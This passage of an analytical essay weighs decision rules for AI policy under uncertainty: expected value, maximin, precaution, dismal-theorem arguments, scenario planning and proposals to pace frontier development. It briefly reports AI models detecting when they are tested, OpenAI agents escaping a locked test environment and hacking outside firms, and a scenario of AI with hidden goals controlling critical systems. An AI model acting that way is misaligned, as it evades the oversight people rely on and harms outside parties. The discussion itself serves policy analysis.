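Waiting to deal with a danger can be irreversible too. Suppose a safeguard costs 2, there is a 30% chance that society will need it, and not having it when needed costs 20. Installing it now costs 2. If people could wait a year, find out whether they needed it and install it only then, the expected cost would be 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so waiting would be better. But if there were a 50% chance that it would be too late by then, the expected cost of waiting would be

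0.3 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20) = 3.3.

In this example, waiting is better only if the chance of being too late is below about 26%. With AI, that chance could be high, because capabilities are growing quickly and institutions respond slowly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year, while passing a new law or training a team of inspectors can take several years.

### Maximin and minimax regret

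Some people think nobody can put even rough probabilities on AI's effects. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Several rules exist for choosing without probabilities.

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between what people get and the best they could have got in the same situation. The table shows both rules applied to three policies, using invented values.

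| Policy | Value if AI is harmless | Value if AI is dangerous | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 100 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Prepare | 90 | −20 | −20 | 20 |
| Stop developing AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin favours stopping, because its worst value is 0. Minimax regret favours preparing. If AI is harmless, preparing yields 90 instead of 100, a regret of 10. If AI is dangerous, it yields −20 instead of 0, a regret of 20. Stopping has a regret of 100 if AI is harmless, because it yields 0 instead of 100.

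Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, so it would still favour stopping if harmless AI were worth a million instead of 100. The philosopher John Rawls defended the rule only for situations where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend precaution in environmental policy. He imagined a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and another that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose the second option if they had no idea of the probabilities.

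A ban on AI doesn't meet Rawls's conditions, because people care a great deal about what they could gain from AI, including the gains in money, health and safety that Sunstein mentions. He doesn't think maximin is always irrational, and suggests asking how much worse the worst outcome is than the others, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Steel criticizes Gardiner on different grounds in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. In situations that meet Rawls's conditions, most other rules recommend the same choice as maximin, so those situations don't show which rule to follow when precautions require large sacrifices.

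A stranger weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose the table had a fourth policy, racing ahead, worth 200 if AI is harmless and −200 if it is dangerous. The largest regret from preparing would rise to 110, because if AI is harmless, racing ahead would yield 200 instead of 90. The largest regret from carrying on would still be 100, so the rule would now favour carrying on. It is hard to see why the possibility of a reckless policy should make preparation a worse idea.

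Rough probabilities make these rules unnecessary. With the values in the table, preparing has the highest expected value if the probability that AI is dangerous is between about 11% and 82%. Sunstein thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is fairly rare and regulators can usually give at least a range.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes a compromise between maximin and expected value. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the improvement a better outcome would bring, multiplied by a weight smaller than the probability of that improvement (for example, the probability squared). Bad outcomes then count for more than under expected value, but a large enough gain can still outweigh them.

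If the probability that AI is dangerous is 10%, carrying on has an expected value of 80 and preparing has one of 79. With Buchak's method and squared probabilities, the values are

- Carry on: −100 + 0.9² × 200 = 62
- Prepare: −20 + 0.9² × 110 ≈ 69
- Stop: 0

A small amount of caution is enough to make preparing the best policy, but not nearly enough to justify stopping.

Buchak argues that reasonable people differ in how much weight they give to bad outcomes. She thinks that when policymakers choose for people whose attitudes they do not know, they should give bad outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person could. She had climate change in mind, and the argument is less clear for AI because someone with an incurable disease might reasonably want to take more risk to get new medicines sooner. A cautious policy could therefore also impose a risk on people who would not choose it.

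### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has a weak and a strong version. Under the weak version, which appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The strong version requires governments to regulate anything that might harm people or the environment, even when the evidence is thin and the rules would cost a lot.

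*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because regulation carries risks too. Strict testing of new drugs protects patients from dangerous ones but delays drugs that would have saved lives. When the American government considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, estimates of the lives it would save ranged from 5 to 112 a year, at a cost of more than $200 million. Some researchers think that spending on this scale makes people poorer and so causes deaths, perhaps as many as thirty in the worst case. The strong principle would therefore forbid both the old limit and the new one.

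It would do the same with AI. Developing advanced AI might lead to a catastrophe, but stopping might leave millions of people to die from diseases that AI would have helped cure. Sunstein argues that people overlook this kind of conflict because they dislike losses more than they value equal gains and tend to look at one risk at a time.

Defenders of the principle have tried to answer him by requiring a minimum of scientific evidence before it applies. Steel finds this inadequate because a precaution's harmful effects can meet the same standard. His own solution is proportionality. A precaution must be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle used to justify it must not also recommend against it. It should also be efficient, meaning that people should choose the cheapest consistent precaution.

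Steel's test rules out some responses to AI but not others. Suppose the principle is "avoid anything that might plausibly cause millions of deaths". If a permanent ban on AI might plausibly cause millions of deaths by preventing cures, the principle cannot justify the ban. It could justify two months of safety tests before the release of a powerful model, unless there was evidence that the delay might also cause millions of deaths. This doesn't show that the safety tests would work, but it does answer the objection that a precautionary principle rules out every precaution it recommends.

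Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but considers it a truism, useful mainly against people who demand proof of harm. Premise 5 needs little more than this truism, because the most common objection to it is that governments should wait until AI's effects are clear. The rest of the case has to come from estimates of probabilities, costs and benefits.

### Pascal's mugging

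Expected value can give absurd results when probabilities are tiny and stakes are vast. In one example, a stranger asks for your wallet, which contains $10, and promises to use magic to bring you $1,000 trillion tomorrow. You think there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that this is true. The expected gain is $1,000, so by expected value you should hand over the wallet. The stranger can offset any further doubt by promising more money. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

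The numbers for AI are very different, though some critics think concern about it has the same structure. In the break-even example, the loss was only 100 times the cost of preparing, and a probability of 1.7% was enough to justify it. At a probability of one in a trillion, preparation would have to prevent a loss a trillion times its cost. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and a 10% chance of causing serious harm if it does, the probability of serious harm is 1%. People routinely insure against risks of that size. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, though the gamble loses slightly less on average.

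A good way to tell the cases apart is to cap the stakes at a familiar level, such as the harm from a severe pandemic or a deep recession. The mugger's offer becomes worthless if the reward cannot exceed a million dollars. The case for preparing for AI still holds under such a cap, as long as the preparation is cheap enough. But some arguments for concern do resemble the mugging. Someone who defends a project because it has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving trillions of future lives is using the size of the stakes to make up for having almost no evidence that the project would help.

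### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008) reaches an even more extreme result, and the same mathematics could apply to AI. People who don't know how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and have to estimate this from limited data, should expect extreme outcomes more often than a normal distribution implies. Their distribution over outcomes has what statisticians call fat tails.

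Let C be future consumption relative to today's and let g be its logarithm, so that g is very negative if consumption collapses. In a standard economic model, the value of an extra unit of consumption is C^(−η), where η measures how quickly this value falls as people get richer. The amount that people should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future is proportional to

E[C^(−η)] = E[e^(−ηg)].

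If g has a normal distribution with a known spread, the expected value of e^(−ηg) is finite, because the probability of a disaster (a very negative g) falls faster than e^(−ηg) grows. If people have to estimate the spread, that probability may fall only as a power of the size of g. Then e^(−ηg) grows faster than the probability falls, and its expected value is infinite. This result, called the dismal theorem, apparently implies that people should give up almost everything they have to guarantee some consumption in the future.

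The economists William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck replied to Weitzman in a 2011 symposium. A central criticism is that the theorem assumes an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. With any upper limit on this value, the expected loss is finite, but it can depend almost entirely on the limit, which data about ordinary losses cannot determine. For example, suppose the probability that a loss exceeds x is 1/√x for every x between 1 and the limit. The expected loss is about 2,000 if the limit is a million and about 63,000 if it is a billion.

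The theorem would also give the same infinite answer for any catastrophe with fat tails, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact, so it cannot help governments divide their money among these risks. In his contribution to the symposium, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the formal theory. One of those ideas applies to AI. When people have little data, unlikely outcomes can dominate the expected loss, so a forecast of the most likely outcome leaves out much of what matters for the decision. That is a good reason to study unlikely outcomes, but not to spend without limit to avoid them.

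### Whether acting now would change anything

If nothing people can do today would change AI's effects, concern about them has drawbacks and no benefits. Someone in 1900 who worried that physics might transform war could not have done anything useful about nuclear weapons, because scientists did not discover fission until 1938. The Franck committee knew enough to give an accurate warning in 1945, but the American government used the bomb anyway. Governments today are in a better position than someone in 1900 because they can test AI systems that already exist, though future systems may work very differently.

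Unpredictability makes preparation less effective. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 100, and a plan costing 1 would prevent 60 of that loss, but only for one kind of disaster. If people know which kind to expect, the plan for it is worth having when the probability of a disaster is above 1.7%. If there are ten equally likely kinds, the plan prevents only 6 on average when a disaster happens, so the probability must be above 17%. A general measure that also costs 1, such as training emergency staff, might prevent 15 in any disaster, which would make it worth having above 6.7%.

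Premise 4 therefore both supports and weakens premise 5. Unpredictability makes large losses more likely and flexibility more valuable, but it also makes useful precautions harder to choose. Which effect is stronger depends on the precaution. Retraining one profession could easily be a waste, while better information about what AI systems can do would help with many outcomes.

### When premises 1 to 4 support premise 5

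Premises 1 to 4 do not imply premise 5 by themselves. They support it under four further conditions:

1. Serious harm is likely enough to justify the cost of the response, after allowing for the chance that the response fails.
2. People have better reasons to expect the response to help than to expect it to do harm.
3. Waiting would lose something, because the response takes time to prepare or the chance to make it may disappear.
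4. The response does not give up benefits that are worth more than the harm it prevents.

Cheap, reversible measures, such as testing models and collecting data on their effects, probably meet these conditions even if the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is only 15%. They cost little compared with the possible losses, and the better information would show people who had been too worried that they could relax.

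Expensive or irreversible measures need much stronger evidence. A long halt to AI development could prevent a catastrophe, but it could also result in many deaths and much lost wealth, and nobody knows how other developers would respond. Unpredictability does not favour either a halt or developing AI as fast as possible. Advocates of a halt must show that the probability of catastrophe is high and that a halt would reduce it. Advocates of the fastest possible development also need strong evidence, because that choice may be just as hard to reverse.

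## What different camps would do now

Governments can shape a technology most easily while few people depend on it, but its effects usually become clear only after many people do. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." In 1910, a city could have restricted cars easily, but few people foresaw smog or suburbs where people needed a car to get to work. By 1960 the problems were obvious, but millions of people had arranged their lives around cars. Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes people can notice quickly and correct easily.

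The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, which can improve so suddenly that policymakers have to act before they have much evidence. Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting may leave society exposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that acting early can entrench ineffective policies. It also notes that AI models increasingly detect when developers are testing them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

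*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns against treating a lack of evidence as a reason to wait, and recommends policies that help produce evidence. The prediction that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, for example, motivated people to look for the damage. AI companies hold most of the data about their own models, so governments may have to require them to share it.

### The economists' statement

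In July 2026, Stanford University's digital economy lab published an open letter saying that institutions "must act now" on AI. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed too.

The four-sentence letter says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The signers mention both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards as possible results. Because of these possibilities, they want leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

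Since the signers make no firm prediction, slow progress until 2036 would not prove them wrong. But readers still have to judge whether preparing now is worthwhile. The letter also names no policy, so its signers could disagree about taxing automation, for example. The signatures show that many prominent economists take the possibility seriously, but not what share of economists agree, because the lab did not survey a sample.

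### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, want governments to help society cope better with surprises. In their 2025 essay, they recommend funding research on risks, collecting reports of incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening the institutions that democracy depends on. They would put many defences outside the AI model. Email filters, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

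They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies. Such restrictions would be hard to enforce as training becomes cheaper, and they would concentrate power. If thousands of products relied on the same few models, a flaw in one model could also affect every product built on it.

A recent discovery in cryptography shows why the ability to respond matters. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group.

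Relying on resilience is risky mainly because defences may spread too slowly. Hospitals and small firms that are slow to adopt AI may be just as slow to adopt defences against it. Resilience also helps less if developers lose control of an AI system. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, as described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden", which would combine resilience with slower development.

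### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord thinks people should plan for many possible arrival dates for transformative AI instead of choosing one. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He worries that ministers who hear about such wide uncertainty will pick the date they prefer, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear would not work, because Ord expects it to last until the changes are almost here, when only crude responses will be possible.

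He recommends that governments and academics give early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. People who already work on AI risk may give it too much attention. He thinks they undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students.

Forecast dates affect how much a long project must achieve to be worth choosing. Suppose a project is worthless if transformative AI arrives before the project is finished. Ord gives a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years, so a five-year project keeps 80% of its expected value. It must achieve more than 1.25 times as much as a project with immediate results to be the better choice. Kokotajlo's forecast, for a somewhat different milestone, gives a 63% chance of arrival by January 2033. A project finishing then would keep 37%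 of its value and would have to achieve more than 2.7 times as much. Some long projects could do that, but Ord notes that direct work on AI safety may also be worth more now, while fewer people are doing it.

Planning for many possible dates will waste some effort. If AI transforms society in 2029, many students will still be in training, and if it does so in 2045, plans built around today's companies and politicians will be out of date. Someone confident about either date would spend the money differently, so Ord's advice depends on his view that nobody has good grounds for such confidence.

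### Scenario planning

Scenario planners describe several possible futures without saying how likely each one is. For the British government's first set of AI scenarios, in 2023, officials and more than 70 experts identified five uncertainties, including how capable AI would become and how much countries would cooperate. Taking two extremes for each gave 32 combinations. Officials eliminated the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

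The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set and treats the loss of jobs as a separate, sixth uncertainty. Its five scenarios are:

| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Jobs | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses in certain roles | Defences contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Considerable losses | Defences struggle |
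| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Some losses, many new jobs | AI is mostly secure |
| Transformation Economy | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Widespread losses | AI is generally safe |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Unemployment above recession levels | AI with hidden goals controls critical systems |

The scenarios leave out any response by the British government, so that officials can test their own policies against them. For instance, a scheme that retrains clerks for other office jobs might work in Slow Burn but would probably fail in Transformation Economy. Officials can also start from a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it.

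In its five scenarios, the Government Office for Science generally assumed that more capable AI would be more widely used, though it acknowledges that AI could be highly capable and still little used. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to that, so a policy could do well in all five scenarios without being tested against one of the main sceptical forecasts.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five scenarios with two endings each in *The future of AI*. It built them mainly around whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one actor or many control advanced AI. In the Plateau scenario, progress levels off by late 2026, and a leading company then gambles on an enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints and investors leave, but useful AI tools keep spreading. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival publishes the weights of a similar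 model, and hackers remove the safeguards and attack businesses and local governments. Progress had not levelled off by late 2026, so planners can now give this scenario less weight.

CFG concludes that a future without disruption is unlikely. That may be true, but its scenarios are not evidence for it, because CFG chose them partly to provoke thought. Detailed stories can also seem more likely than they are. If a story has 20 steps and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has about a 1.2% chance. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group's estimate for a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland was more than three times another group's estimate for a break alone, even though two events together can't be more likely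 than one of them. People can use scenarios to find ways a plan might fail, but not to estimate how likely it is to fail.

### Commitments triggered by thresholds

A company or government can also commit now to act later if tests show that AI has reached a specified capability. People who disagree about timelines may accept the same commitment, because sceptics expect never to have to carry it out. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks describing how they would manage risks as their models improved. Most such efforts are voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legal requirements.

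Some frameworks require safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, while others require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive. In 2025, several companies added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman have since proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which developers could cross only after proving that their safeguards work.

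The right threshold is hard to choose. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build. At the latest growth rate that METR measured, work on it has to begin by the time AI's time horizon reaches a tenth of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of seven months, it could wait until the horizon reached about a third of that level. Measurement errors can be as large as these margins. The top of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than twelve times the bottom. A lower threshold would reduce the danger of acting too late but cause more false alarms, and sceptics would have to accept precautions they consider unnecessary.

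### Slowing development

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta, published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Senior executives were among the signers (Nolan, 2026), and Willison (2026) later put the total at 1,324. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown now (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

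The signers' reason is that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Suppose two companies each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer to slow down together. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make slowing down the better choice. If the companies feared a catastrophe so much that slowing down together was worth 5 to each, they would not need a penalty, but each would still need to know that the other had slowed down. Tools for checking whether a company has slowed down would be useful in both cases.

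Dario Amodei called for slower development in September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the general direction. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described reluctance in Washington. Lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws by early December.

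Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines possible legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. He suggests the government should be able to block training or releases. He also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve future models. An agency could extend this period. Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely.

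A wait of 60 to 90 days would limit development to four to six generations of models a year, with each generation helping to build the next. The wait would therefore matter most if AI sped up research so much that a new generation would otherwise take only weeks. The rule would also need a good definition of "much more capable", or companies could avoid it by making many small improvements.

Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of only 14 days. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei says helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

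The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each generation of AI hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if people lose control of AI after six more generations, these waits will have delayed this by 84 days. By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months. Both figures are probably too high, because researchers could keep working with older models during the waits. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if its competitors don't. Amodei thinks a leading company can influence others to adopt safer practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. They disagree partly about whether other companies would follow a leader that stopped or just replace it.

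Opponents of regulation complain that large companies would use it to keep out competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" for this reason. He argues that fixed costs would fall hardest on small companies. An audit costing $10 million would take 0.02% of OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up with $10 million in sales. Legislators could avoid most of this problem by covering only the most capable models, and the waiting period would mainly burden the leading companies. But this would exempt smaller models that anyone can download and modify, which also worry safety advocates.

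Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have won little support outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race. His criticism is a reason for legislators to write the rules independently, but it does not show that a waiting period would fail.

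### Present harms and future ones

Some critics think that attention to future AI draws effort away from helping people whom AI is already harming. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors made this case in 2023, in response to an open letter calling for a six-month pause. They wanted regulators to focus on problems such as exploited workers, synthetic media and the concentration of power, and to hold companies responsible for them. Present harms are also easier to study, because regulators can interview the victims and check whether a remedy works.

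A common reply is that people can worry about one AI risk without worrying less about others. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Reading headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence about public opinion, but legislators' time and research budgets are more limited than people's capacity to worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, narrowed its scope to emerging risks and left bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, to other bodies such as a United Nations panel.

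Some measures would help with both kinds of problem. Incident reports, for example, could reveal a chatbot that encourages delusions or an agent that escapes from a test. Other measures compete for the same money, and the critics have a stronger case there, particularly against projects that would be useful only if AGI arrived very soon.

### Measures for short and long timelines

The table compares what several measures would achieve if transformative AI arrived by 2030 or only after 2045.

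| Measure | Arrival by 2030 | Arrival after 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing and incident reports | Earlier warning of dangerous abilities | Better regulation of ordinary AI products |
| Fixing software and keeping emergency backups | Less damage from AI attacks | Less damage from ordinary attacks and failures |
| Tools for verifying a slowdown | A slowdown becomes possible | Some tools become obsolete |
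| Benefits that rise automatically with unemployment | Quick help for displaced workers | Little extra cost until unemployment rises |
| Founding research fields | Most of the work comes too late | Possibly very large benefits |
| A long halt starting now | More time to make AI safe, if others comply | Years of lost benefits for little gain in safety |

The first four are worth considering on either timeline if they are well designed and not too expensive. The automatic benefits would address the economists' concern without anyone having to forecast how many jobs AI will replace, and governments can measure unemployment more reliably than AI capabilities. A 60-to-90-day wait is fairly easy to reverse, but its drawbacks would grow if legislators kept it for decades without needing it.

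A halt starting now makes sense mainly if transformative AI is close. Founding a research field or waiting for conclusive evidence makes sense mainly if it is still far off. If legislators started work in 2030 on a law that took three years to pass, Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 63% chance that the law would come too late.
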